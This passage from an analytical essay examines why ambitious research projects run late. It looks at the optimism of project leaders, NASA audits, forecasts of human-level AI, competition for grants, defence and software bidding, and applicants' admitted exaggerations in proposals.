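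Besides optimism, past spending influenced the inventors. Those who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000, which suggests that some were trying to recover money they had lost. The inventors had also chosen to pay for an assessment, so they may differ from inventors who never asked for one. The study measured spending, so it does not show whether the inventors misjudged schedules. An inventor who persists too long must overestimate the chance of success or the reward, but does not necessarily underestimate how long the work will take.

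A review by Åstebro and colleagues found no single explanation for why people start businesses. Correlations between general optimism and entrepreneurship were perhaps the strongest evidence that any kind of overconfidence plays a part. It is reasonable to expect a similar link among people who start research projects with poor odds, though founders and inventors risk their own savings, while researchers mostly risk time and other people's money.

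### Confidence wins clients

Funders may also select for optimism if they prefer applicants who sound sure of themselves. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when several of them competed for the same customers.

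*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post about the research, describes how this happened. The customers had to guess weights, and before choosing an adviser they could see how confident each one was but not which answer each had given. The most confident advisers found the most buyers, and the advisers gave increasingly narrow answers as the game went on. In later rounds customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

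The game favoured confident advisers, but it also made individual advisers express more confidence over time. Some may have come to believe their own answers, and others may have learned that confidence was rewarded. The experiments show how competition could reward overconfidence, but not whether a winning applicant is an optimist or is only acting like one.

Confidence also differs from optimism. A researcher who is certain that a project will take 12 years is more confident, but less optimistic, than one who hesitantly guesses four. Preferring confident applicants would shorten schedules only if confident people also tend to give early dates, or if reviewers treat an early date as a sign of confidence.

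Colleagues may reward confidence too, before any funder is involved. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies, the first three of which found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. If a laboratory works the same way, its members may let the most confident person lead the most ambitious project.

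A follow-up paper, *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, notes that the groups in the original studies were unlikely to discover how able anyone really was. This is an important limit on applying the findings to workplaces where people soon see each other's results. It matters less for long-shot projects, whose leaders may be in charge for years before anyone can compare the promised schedule with how long the work took.

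### NASA's project managers

Some of the closest evidence on research leaders comes from NASA, whose missions are often the first of their kind and often launch late. *NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General based on interviews with 85 people, including administrators, project managers and outsiders, describes a "culture of optimism" at every level of the agency. One project manager told the auditors, "We do things that are hard and we hire starry-eyed people." Managers considered this optimism essential to their work.

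Every project manager whom the auditors asked called their project a success, although many of the projects had run late or over budget. The managers were describing results, not predicting them, and nearly all of them defined success as meeting technical goals, as did the project plans. The auditors checked seven plans, and none had success criteria for cost or schedule. NASA had adopted a goal of completing its major projects within 110 percent of their planned cost and schedule, but the auditors found that this had not yet changed how managers thought. The answers show that managers gave schedules little weight, which could make them careless about estimates even if they were not optimistic.

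The Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that put the Curiosity rover on Mars, provides better evidence because two groups assessed the same project. Many of its senior managers had come from the Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed successfully in 2004. Between 2002 and 2004, an independent team wrote eight reports on the new mission's costs. In four of them, the team questioned whether the project's 30 percent reserve for unexpected problems was enough and recommended 50 to 70 percent, because the mission was complex, had an aggressive schedule and would carry nuclear material.

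The managers kept the 30 percent reserve and later presented it as a strength. In 2006 another independent assessment recommended adding $105 million, but they did not do that either. By 2007 they admitted that the reserve was $50 million to $100 million too small. NASA increased it and let the work continue, although its own assessors saw very little chance of meeting the launch date. The mission missed its 2009 launch window and launched in November 2011. Its development cost rose from $969 million to $1.77 billion.

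Program officials told the auditors that confidence from the earlier rovers had led senior managers to accept optimistic estimates and discount the independent ones. If so, the managers gave more weight to one past success than to the problems in front of them. The case is close to a comparison between a project's leaders and equally informed people who are not leading it, and the independent estimates were more accurate.

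The managers' scheduling error was probably smaller than the two-year delay. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come only every 26 months, so a spacecraft that is ready three months late has to wait about two years. The managers' reserve also followed the guidelines of the laboratory that ran the project. A low estimate could have had a motive besides optimism, because NASA staff expected the agency to find more money for a project that ran short.

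The auditors used the mission to illustrate a problem, so we can't tell from it how often managers are wrong when they overrule independent estimates. That is hard to find out, partly because some projects are cancelled before their final cost is known. The same audit covered a small X-ray telescope whose managers said they could finish it for $135 million, while an independent estimate predicted a cost of $150 million and a delay. NASA cancelled the telescope in May 2012, before either estimate could be tested.

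NASA's culture could also have made people optimistic after they joined. The auditors trace that culture to the Moon landings and later successes, from which staff learned that the agency could overcome almost anything. One manager's comment about hiring starry-eyed people suggests selection, but it is only an opinion. None of the studies described here compared confidential estimates from leaders of research programmes with estimates from people who had turned down the same projects. The case for selection among research leaders is therefore based on the entry model and on evidence from founders and inventors.

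### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts about AI are one way to check whether people who enter an ambitious field are too optimistic about it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, and researchers who think it is impossible or a century away have little reason to work on it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, compared predictions of when AI would reach human level. The median date from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, and the remaining forecasters gave later dates than either group of researchers, but the samples of futurists and remaining forecasters were small.

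AI Impacts attributed part of the gap to selection bias. It argued that the bias was probably no larger than the gap, and that most of it came from the AGI researchers, because they were a small group that had selected itself from a much larger one. It also acknowledged that AGI researchers might know more. Both samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

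People who expect a result soon may also be more likely to publish their predictions. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects their predictions will find only early ones. AI Impacts found that public statements gave earlier dates than surveys, by less than a decade at the median. Proposals could have the same bias, since researchers who expect no result within a grant's lifetime have no result to promise.

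For decades the optimists in AI were wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recent optimists have done much better. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often do a skilled programmer's full day of work unaided. They still could not do every job that people do, so nobody can yet say exactly how far off each group's median forecast was. But progress has been much closer to what people who predicted early dates expected than to what those who allowed another two decades did.

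Correcting the AGI researchers' dates by adding twenty years would have made their forecasts worse. The larger group was more representative of AI researchers, but that did not make it more accurate. People may have entered the subfield because they saw something the others had missed.

The entry model can allow for this. Suppose half of the variance in researchers' estimates reflects real differences in how quickly they could finish the project, and the other half is error. With the same 7-year cutoff, those who start still expect to need 5.6 years but now take about 7.5, an overrun factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. Someone who ignored their estimates and assumed the field's average of 10 years would be as far off in the other direction. A funder should therefore lengthen the leaders' schedules, but by less than the full gap between their estimates and everyone else's.

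We can't tell from the AI forecasts how much of such a gap comes from knowledge. All the forecasters were predicting the same event, so a whole group could be right by luck, though the optimists of the 1960s were wrong. A Swedish study that Åstebro and colleagues review compared forecasts with many more outcomes. It used 153 monthly surveys between 1996 and 2009 that asked people what they expected to happen to the national economy. Entrepreneurs were more optimistic than other people, and their forecasts were also more accurate.

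But those forecasts were about the national economy and the arrival of human-level AI, not projects the forecasters ran themselves. A researcher can be right that a field will advance quickly and still be wrong about how soon one team will finish its part. The owners in Cooper's survey were roughly right about businesses like theirs but much too hopeful about their own. A good record of predicting the field is therefore weak evidence that an applicant's own schedule is realistic.

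## Does competition for grants reward short schedules?

Competition rewards short schedules if funders prefer early dates and rarely penalise anyone for missing them. The studies closest to research grants do not test this directly, because they measured the wording of proposals or the length of grants, not promised dates. Auditors of US defence spending blame competition for optimistic schedules, but they had no programmes free of competition to compare with.

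### How applicants undercut each other

Two applicants compete for one grant from the foundation, and each privately expects to need 8 years. The foundation considers their proposals equally good, so it picks the one with the shorter schedule, and the winner faces no penalty for missing the date.

1. If both promise 8 years, the foundation tosses a coin and each has an even chance.
2. If one promises 7.5 years instead, that applicant is certain to win.
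3. The other can respond with 7 years, and so on down.
4. The undercutting stops at the shortest schedule the foundation would believe, say 4 years, because it rejects anything shorter.

The applicants don't need to see each other's proposals. Each can work out that proposing 8 years would lose, and propose 4 from the start. Each then has an even chance of winning, just as if both had been honest, so neither gains from the exaggeration. If the work takes 8 years, the overrun factor is 2, entirely because of shading.

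The foundation does worse than before because it can no longer learn anything from the promises. If one applicant needed 6 years and the other 10, both would still promise 4, and the foundation would pick the slower project half the time. With honest schedules, it would always have picked the faster one.

Promising a shorter schedule than rivals becomes more tempting as the number of applicants grows. Ten equal and honest applicants each have a 10 percent chance of winning. If the shortest schedule wins, an applicant who promises to finish slightly sooner multiplies that chance by ten, compared with two when there are only two applicants. Real competitions can be about that selective. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) compares seven major funders and reports success rates in 2020 ranging from 11 percent at the Wellcome Trust to 33 percent at the German Research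 Foundation. Review panels weigh many things besides the schedule, so a short one never guarantees a grant, but even a small advantage is worth having when most applicants fail.

### When the funder allows for exaggeration

An experienced foundation might assume that all applicants promise 25 percent less time than they expect to need, and correct for it by dividing each promise by 0.75. This correction misjudges anyone who understates by more or less than 25 percent.

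| Applicant | Believes | Promises | Foundation's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 years | 8 years | 10.7 years |
| Shades by 25 percent | 8 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Shades by 50 percent | 10 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |

The honest applicant now looks slowest, even though the applicant who looks fastest expects to take the longest. Because the foundation assumes that applicants understate their schedules, someone who expects to need 8 years and would rather say so has to promise 6 to be understood correctly. Such an applicant may not consider this lying, since everyone involved expects the foundation to make that adjustment.

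The problem extends beyond schedules. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) consider a funder who asks applicants how many extra papers a grant would let them publish and funds whoever gives the highest number. This gives every applicant a reason to exaggerate.

### Fixed terms and inflated scope

Many applicants can't compete by proposing a shorter schedule, because the funder sets the length of the grant. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) examined more than 200,000 grants to large US research universities and found that the median grant lasted three years and very few lasted longer than six. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, limits each segment of a grant to five years.

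When all grants last five years, an applicant can still stand out by promising more work. A researcher who expects eight experiments to take a year each might promise all eight within the grant. This is the same exaggeration as promising an eight-year project in five years, since the researcher expects the work to take 8 / 5 = 1.6 times as long as promised.

Exaggerating how much work will fit in a grant is harder to detect. After five years, the money runs out and the grant closes on schedule, even though the researcher has completed only five of the promised experiments. A funder who compared only planned and actual end dates would record an overrun factor of 1. To find the exaggeration, the funder would have to check how much of the promised work the researcher had finished, or how long the rest took under later grants.

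Even with a fixed term, the researcher could avoid exaggerating by promising five experiments and describing the other three as later work. Whether the researcher would then lose the grant depends on how reviewers judge a modest plan. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (Müller, 2026), a medical researcher with almost four decades of experience as an applicant and evaluator writes that mediocre projects win because their work plans are detailed and their deliverables concrete, while excellent researchers lose funding for admitting uncertainty.

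This is one insider's opinion, and Müller also argues that competition pushes applicants towards research whose results they can credibly promise. An applicant who replaces a long shot with a safe, incremental project may well finish on time, so competition could make the average funded project more punctual while making the remaining long shots look worse on paper.

### Promotional language and AI-written proposals

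Some of the best data on what wins research grants come from studies that include rejected proposals. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research, and 2,439 applications to the NIH from one American university. They counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", that a writer could replace with something neutral without changing the information in the sentence.

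About 1 percent of the words in a typical proposal were promotional. After the researchers adjusted for applicants' records, the amount requested and other factors, each additional percentage point was associated with 1.47 times the odds of funding at Novo Nordisk and 1.51 times at the NIH. But a full percentage point would double the usual amount. A more ordinary difference of 0.4 points, one standard deviation, would raise a Novo Nordisk applicant's chance from the average of 17.4 percent to a little under 20 percent. Applicants' previous work and grants mattered more than promotional language.

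Even this modest association may arise because reviewers reward new ideas, which applicants naturally describe as new, rather than because hype persuades them. Qiu and colleagues point to another study in which proposals with more promotional language were also more novel and led to more highly cited papers.

The study did not measure whether applicants who used more promotional words also promised earlier dates or more work per year, so its findings are not direct evidence about schedules. A proposal can call its method revolutionary and still allow twelve years to develop it.

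Applicants can easily improve their wording with AI. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied proposals from two large American universities to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic fields. They estimated how much of each abstract AI had written or revised by comparing its vocabulary with that of older abstracts and AI-rewritten versions. They then compared each researcher's more AI-assisted proposals with that researcher's other proposals.

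At the NIH, AI use at the 75th percentile was associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher than AI use at the 25th. At the NSF, there was no detectable difference. If reviewers everywhere rewarded polish, both agencies should have shown an effect.

The NIH result may reflect fit with the agency's interests rather than polish, since proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to work the agency had recently funded. Funded NIH projects with high AI use also produced about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two, which would be surprising if AI mainly helped applicants sell empty plans. But the study found only correlations, and researchers may use AI more on proposals that are stronger for other reasons. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, looked for signs of AI writing in a much larger set of 221,425 abstracts, but all came from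 funded grants, so they can't show whether AI improved applicants' chances.

The change in work plans may matter more for schedules. Müller notes that AI can now generate a coherent plan, which used to be a sign of serious preparation. A researcher who wanted to promise eight experiments in five years once had to work out how they might fit together, and might have noticed that they didn't. AI can produce a convincing timetable for all eight in minutes. The proposals that Qian and colleagues studied had start dates up to 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

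### Would longer grants slow researchers down?

Myers and Tham tested how the length of a grant affects researchers' priorities. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant with a randomly chosen value between $100,000 and $2 million and a randomly chosen length between 2 and 10 years. Each professor then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow. The list included working faster and taking on riskier projects.

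Overall, 36 percent chose to work faster. Each doubling of a grant's length lowered that share by about 4 percentage points, and larger grants also lowered it. Myers and Tham infer that scientists who race are, to a significant extent, racing for money. But changes of the size that funders realistically make, 15 to 30 percent, changed the share by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

The experiment suggests that short grants put some pressure on researchers to hurry, but it did not test whether competition leads them to promise short schedules. The professors had already "won" the money and did not have to propose anything. Myers and Tham removed competition on purpose, to separate the effect of a grant's design from the effect of who applies. The grants were also hypothetical, and only about 3 percent of the professors invited completed the survey.

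In a second experiment, the researchers asked the professors how much money they would give up for more time. On average they would give up only about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant for another year, even though the researchers had told them that they could not otherwise extend it and would lose any unspent money. Professors apparently don't see the length of a single grant as much of a constraint, perhaps because they expect to win others. If so, a researcher may accept three years for a programme that will need ten and count on later grants for the rest.

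### Competition for defence money

*Space Acquisitions* (Chaplain, 2009) is testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It states that the Department of Defense starts more weapons programmes than it can afford, and that the resulting competition for funds "encourages low cost estimating, optimistic scheduling, overpromising, suppressing bad news".

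The testimony compares the time that military satellite programmes originally expected to need before providing a first usable service with their latest estimates.

| Programme | Estimate at the start | Estimate in 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wideband Global SATCOM (communications) | 49 months | 98 months | 2.0 |
| Advanced Extremely High Frequency (protected communications) | 82 months | 141 months | 1.7 |
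| NPOESS (weather) | 107 months | 128 months | 1.2 |
| Mobile User Objective System (communications) | 66 months | 77 months | 1.2 |

These ratios are not final overrun factors, since the programmes were still under way. The weather programme's ratio also understates how far it fell short of its plan, because by 2009 it had dropped two of its six planned satellites and several instruments. As with a fixed-term grant, part of the shortfall was work left undone.

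Paul Francis, another GAO official, explained the incentive at an October 2013 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Twenty-Five Years of Acquisition Reform* (2014). A company developing a product for sale treats the development cost as an expense and earns nothing until the product reaches customers. A weapons programme brings in money during development, as long as it stays in the budget. Francis said that realistic estimates are usually higher, which doesn't help a programme compete. Early test results can be inconvenient for the same reason.

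Competition for grants could produce short schedules even when applicants don't lie. An applicant who suspects that a pilot study would show the project needs eight years can skip the pilot and go on sincerely believing it will take four. Because the applicant's private estimate then matches the promised schedule, a confidential survey would count this as optimism, even though competition had caused it.

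Funders may not want a realistic figure either. Pierre Chao, a defence analyst, told the same hearing that the system has a "structural incentive to lie to itself". The contractor wants to submit a low bid, the department wants to accept it so that the programme can begin, and Congress wants the jobs. A foundation's staff could be in a similar position if they have to persuade a board to fund a long shot, since a four-year project is easier to argue for than an eight-year one. They might then have little interest in asking whether the applicant believes the shorter estimate.

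GAO's criticism has changed little since then. Its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a budget process that makes the department secure long-range funding before it fully understands what a programme involves, and early reviews that approve programmes based on "overly optimistic assumptions". In another 2026 report, GAO found that several of the costliest programmes were postponing important interim milestones or had not set new delivery dates, which raised doubts about the dates they still gave.

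All this is the judgement of experts who have audited many programmes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Chaplain also attributed the delays to the department starting programmes before it has proved the technology, when nobody can accurately estimate how long they will take. The two causes are connected, because full programmes attract more money than efforts to test a technology. Competition can therefore lead the department to start programmes when even honest estimates are very noisy, which makes the winner's curse worse.

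### Bids for software projects

Software buyers can choose how much weight to give a low bid, so their choices allow a comparison between a price competition and something closer to a competition on merit. Jørgensen reports in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* that, after the 35-company bidding round mentioned earlier, the researchers hired four of the bidders to build the software separately. They chose one mainly for its low price, two for a mixture of price and competence, and one mainly for its competence.

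The three companies chosen partly or mainly on price exceeded their cost estimates by 130 to 174 percent. The one chosen for competence exceeded its estimate by 15 percent, but its price was more than seven times that of the cheapest. Lower bidders also needed more of the client's time for support and supervision.

The comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only four companies, and it concerns costs rather than schedules. It also can't show that the low bidders misrepresented anything, since a winner's curse would produce the same pattern from honest bids. Jørgensen thinks ignorance explains much of the difference. Companies with relevant experience bid about 60 percent more than those without it, and another study found a similar gap when people were only estimating costs, with no contract to win.

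There is some evidence that competition changes the bids themselves. Managers told Jørgensen that when they faced many rivals, they usually bid as normal or more aggressively. According to economic theory, they should generally bid less aggressively, because more rivals mean a stronger winner's curse. A manager who lowers a bid because of the number of rivals has learned nothing new about the work, so the reduction is either shading or a smaller profit margin. A research schedule contains no profit margin, so a similar cut there would be shading.

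Jørgensen also reports that telling companies the client's budget tends to pull their estimates towards it, and that an unrealistically low budget makes them too optimistic. A published grant term might affect researchers in the same way. If a call for proposals offers three years, applicants may start from three years when estimating the project's length, and come to believe that the project fits.

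### What limits the exaggeration

The undercutting in the first example stopped at 4 years because reviewers can reject a schedule they find implausible. More realistically, their doubts would grow as the promised schedule got shorter. The invented figures below show how an applicant who expects to need 8 years might weigh those doubts against the appeal of an early result.

| Promised schedule | Chance that reviewers believe it | Chance of winning if they do | Overall chance |
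|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 years | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 4 years | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| 2 years | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The applicant does best by promising 6 years. Sceptical reviewers have prevented the most unrealistic promises, but an honest applicant is still at a disadvantage. To remove that disadvantage, reviewers would have to doubt a 6-year promise enough to cancel its extra appeal.

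Reviewers are probably least able to judge whether a schedule is realistic when the project is a long shot. A specialist can say that a routine clinical trial won't finish in a year because many similar trials have taken longer, but nobody has built the foundation's deception detector before. Müller adds that conflict-of-interest rules often exclude the people who know a specialised field best, since they have worked with the applicants. The remaining reviewers have to rely more on how the proposal looks.

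In theory, funders can make honesty the best policy for applicants by checking their claims. In a model by Carnehl and colleagues, the funder investigates the most impressive claim, if it is impressive enough, and refuses the grant if the claim is false. Applicants then tell the truth because they expect an exaggeration to be discovered. But the model assumes that an investigation uncovers everything the applicant knows. Reviewers can check whether a laboratory has the equipment it needs, but not how long its director privately expects the work to take.

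Competition may also lead to better plans. Myers found that professors who expected to spend more time raising money did not expect to spend less time on research, after he controlled for funding and other factors. He also cites a survey in which applicants for US federal grants said that 38 percent of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Some of that effort might reveal problems that would otherwise cause delays. But applicants mostly plan by thinking through the steps of their own project, the approach that Kahneman and Tversky blamed for short estimates.

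### An experiment on the promised date

None of these studies changed the promised date and left the rest of the proposal alone. A funder could do so with real proposals, if the applicants agreed:

1. Make three versions of each proposal, promising the same result in 4, 6 or 8 years.
2. Keep the total budget the same in all three, so that reviewers don't prefer the short version just because it is cheaper.
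3. Show each reviewer only one version of a given proposal, chosen at random.
4. Ask for a score, a funding recommendation and the reviewer's own estimate of how long the work would take.
5. Use these reviews only for the experiment, and decide on the grant from the original proposal.

If the 4-year version scored best, applicants would have an incentive to promise shorter schedules. If the 6-year version scored best, that would mean reviewers like early dates but distrust very early ones. If all three scored the same, reviewers would not be rewarding short schedules, though a programme officer or board might still do so later. The reviewers' own estimates would show whether they believed the promised schedule or silently corrected it.

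The experiment would need a fairly large funder. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in scores would take about 390 independent reviews of each version, or nearly 1,200 in all. Detecting a rise in funding recommendations from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100 reviews of each version.

For grants with a fixed term, the funder could instead vary the amount of promised work, for example three, five or eight experiments in the same five years. That version may matter more in practice, because most applicants have little freedom to choose the end date.

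## Do applicants knowingly promise more than they believe?

Many applicants admit to exaggerating in grant proposals, but the researchers who questioned them asked about predictions and benefits, not dates. These admissions make it plausible that applicants also knowingly promise earlier dates than they expect to meet. The lateness of funded projects adds little evidence of this, because applicants who win funding with honest but short estimates also finish late.

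### What applicants admit

*Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who had dealt with the Research Foundation–Flanders, the main research funder in Dutch-speaking Belgium. In 2021 the foundation funded about one in five project applications (266 of 1,297). The researchers kept 704 responses, 541 of them from grant applicants.

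Respondents rated how often they had engaged in various practices in the past ten years, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("almost always"). The most common was overstating confidence in a proposal's predictions. About 75 percent had done it at least sometimes (a score of 2 or more), and 28 percent had done it regularly (4 or more). Someone who exaggerated once in ten years could fairly answer 2, so the 28 percent figure better indicates how many people do it habitually.

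A "prediction" in a proposal may be an expected scientific result rather than a date. Even when it is a date, an applicant can overstate their confidence without shortening the schedule. Suppose an applicant thinks there is an even chance of finishing within four years and a one-in-four chance of needing more than eight. If they write "we will finish in four years", they hide a serious risk of delay, but four years is still their median estimate.

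The respondents were also a convenience sample. The foundation sent 1,748 emails and advertised the survey in a newsletter, so the response rate is unknown. Some respondents may have understated what they did because Conix and colleagues had told them these practices were questionable. But the researchers note that overstating confidence has few or no consequences, which gives people less reason to hide it.

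Conix and colleagues expected people who won more grants to report more questionable practices, but they found no link. This doesn't show that exaggeration fails to win grants, because success rates were self-reported and the measure of questionable practices combined everything in the survey, including careless reviewing. There would also be no link if nearly everyone exaggerated equally, since no one would gain an advantage.

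Interviews give a better idea of what applicants are thinking. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia about impact statements, the part of a proposal that describes how the research will benefit society. In The Conversation article *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, they quote a British professor on such claims: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

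That answer describes strategic misrepresentation. But social benefits are vaguer than dates and may take decades to appear, so exaggerating them is safer than promising an early date. The interviewees felt the most pressure to embellish when their work had no obvious use, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. Applicants proposing long shots may feel similar pressure, since they too have little to show in the near term.

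Some applicants may not have a realistic schedule in mind. In Meirmans (2024), *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, a young Dutch scientist says, "You write a cool proposal and decide later what's actually possible." Someone who works this way isn't hiding a longer estimate, because they haven't made one yet. The proposal is still misleading, since the foundation will assume the applicant has thought about the schedule.

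Other researchers in the same study described a deception that would make projects appear to finish on time. Senior Dutch medical researchers said that applicants do experiments before applying, then present the results as predictions. One said that two-thirds of the paper has to exist before the grant does. Suppose a project needs six years, and the applicant has secretly finished four years of work before requesting a three-year grant. The remaining work takes two years, so the funder records an overrun factor of 0.67. This is harder with a long shot, because few teams can afford to complete most of one without a grant.

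Meirmans originally planned to test whether competition increases misconduct, by comparing the Netherlands, where 20 to 30 percent of applications succeed, with Switzerland, where 50 to 60 percent do. Only 9 percent of the comments concerned sloppy or dishonest research, and those that blamed pressure to publish came almost entirely from young researchers in Switzerland. But the analysis covered only 53 people, and she was thinking mostly of misconduct in research and publishing, not in proposals.

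Transport planners have made the clearest admissions. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes one who said that planners often know the real costs and know that the budget is too low, but politicians do not want to hear it because a high cost reduces the chance of national funding. In these cases planners privately expect a higher cost than the one submitted, although the admission concerns money rather than time.

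Another planner told Martin Wachs, who pioneered this research, about repeatedly lowering a cost forecast and raising a passenger forecast because a local politician wanted better figures to compete for a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Something similar could happen in a laboratory if a junior researcher estimates eight years and the director writes four in the proposal. If a funder asked only the director, the director might say four years and sincerely believe it.

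Wachs called the abuse of forecasts "nearly universal". Flyvbjerg, whose doctorate he had supervised, heard similar accounts from other planners more than a decade later. The interviews establish that some planners knowingly submit false figures, but not what share of the average overrun those false figures explain.

### Do overruns prove that someone lied?

Flyvbjerg tried to answer this question with statistics. He considered three explanations for wrong forecasts: honest technical error, optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. He thought that if the errors were honest technical ones, about as many projects would come in under budget as over it, which is not what happens. He also doubted that optimism could explain the pattern among experienced professionals, which left misrepresentation.

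The errors are one-sided. The original data covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and about 222 of them (86 percent) went over budget. If overruns and underruns were equally likely, we would expect about 129 overruns, and chance would seldom move that number by more than 16. Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right that luck cannot explain the difference.

But a process of elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete, and Eliasson points out that this list left out the winner's curse. In the competition between ten honest applicants, the winners' errors were even more one-sided than those in Flyvbjerg's data.

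Planners may also be honestly giving the most likely cost, which tends to be too low for the same reason as the most likely time for a task. This explanation seems too weak on its own. The average overrun in Flyvbjerg's data was 28 percent. If costs followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, honest "most likely" estimates with that average overrun would be too low for about 66 percent of projects, but the estimates in the data were too low for 86 percent.

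Road traffic is an exception to the one-sided pattern. Half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, and actual traffic was on average 9.5 percent higher than forecast. If governments had chosen roads for their high traffic forecasts, the winner's curse should have made actual traffic fall short. Perhaps the forecasts had little influence on which roads governments built. In that case planners also had little reason to inflate them, so the exception is consistent with both selection and misrepresentation as explanations of the pattern.

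### The dispute over technical causes

Other critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), argued in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* that "error or lie" is a false dichotomy that does not fit how governments procure large projects. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the two critics attributed overruns mainly to complexity and to changes in scope, meaning what the project is supposed to deliver.

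Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that scope changes are real but are not the root cause. Planners know that projects grow, that ground conditions can be unexpected and that the weather can be bad, yet they keep allowing too little for these risks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also rejected the charge of a false dichotomy, since Flyvbjerg had already written in 2009 that delusion and deception can occur in the same project.

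Whether a change counts against the original estimate depends on whether the planner could have allowed for it. Suppose the foundation's deception detector takes six years instead of four because new AI models defeat the first version. The team should have allowed for this if similar tools had often needed rebuilding. But if the foundation asks halfway through for a detector that also works on speech, which adds two years, the original four-year estimate may have been good. To tell these cases apart, the foundation would have to record why the schedule changed and how much time each change added. Eliasson found that Swedish project records rarely contain the equivalent information about costs.

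The two sides also disagreed about when to start measuring. Flyvbjerg compared the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build, because he wanted to know whether the decision makers had good information. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget in the construction contract, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. For grants, the date that matters is the one in the submitted proposal. If a funder let winners revise their schedules before signing the grant agreement and measured lateness from the revised date, it would miss any shading that the revision had removed.

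The argument ended without agreement. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, wrote that the evidence for the planning fallacy as an explanation of overruns rested on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, answered that the critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors listed in the earlier reply. Much of the exchange was about samples, baselines and statistical tests. Flyvbjerg's side could be right about all of these without showing what a planner privately believed, which only the interviews bear on.

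### Following projects from their first plan

The Swedish data are better for judging these explanations because they begin early and include unfinished projects. Eliasson tracked 292 road and rail investments that first appeared in a national plan in 2010 or later and were in at least two plans. Studies of completed projects miss those that a government cancelled or is still building. The Swedish study greatly reduces that problem, but it can't remove the winner's curse from the initial selection of projects, since it has no cost data for ideas that never entered a plan.

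Estimated costs rose for about 70 percent of projects between the first plan and the point when construction could begin. The average rise of almost 60 percent came mostly from a minority of projects with very large increases. The most common change was close to zero, and a quarter of projects had increases of 50 percent or more.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that all planners routinely lower their estimates. If they all cut them by about a third, the typical estimate would later rise by about half, and the most common change would be well above zero. A minority of promoters could still have lied heavily. The pattern also counts against the simplest version of the winner's curse, in which errors are symmetrical, because choosing projects with low estimates would also shift the most common change upwards. Skewed errors fit better, since most early estimates would then be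 nearly right and a few badly wrong.

Sweden's Transport Administration, which plans and builds all these projects, has little motive to understate costs, because its budget depends on the government's total infrastructure grant and not on its estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters, such as a town that wants a railway station, have much more to gain from low estimates. Eliasson also notes that the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has properly assessed it. Research applicants write the estimate and receive the money, so their motives are closer to the town's than to the agency's.

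Eliasson takes the accuracy of the agency's later estimates as evidence that its methods do not systematically produce low figures. That accuracy also suggests that the planners are not the kind of optimists who underestimate no matter how much they know, since they should then have underestimated at the later stage too. But by then they had a detailed design and had tested the soil. A team working on a long shot may not reach a comparable stage until the work is nearly finished.

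Eliasson considers the cause of a low estimate less important than it might seem, because the remedy either way is to reconsider the project when its estimate rises. That may be enough for a government that can cancel a railway before building it. But a foundation reading a new proposal has to decide how to interpret the completion date, and it helps to know whether the applicant would privately give a later one.

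### When the incentive changes the belief

An applicant who spends months preparing to convince a foundation that four years is enough may come to believe it, so even a truthful private answer might not reveal the effect of competition.

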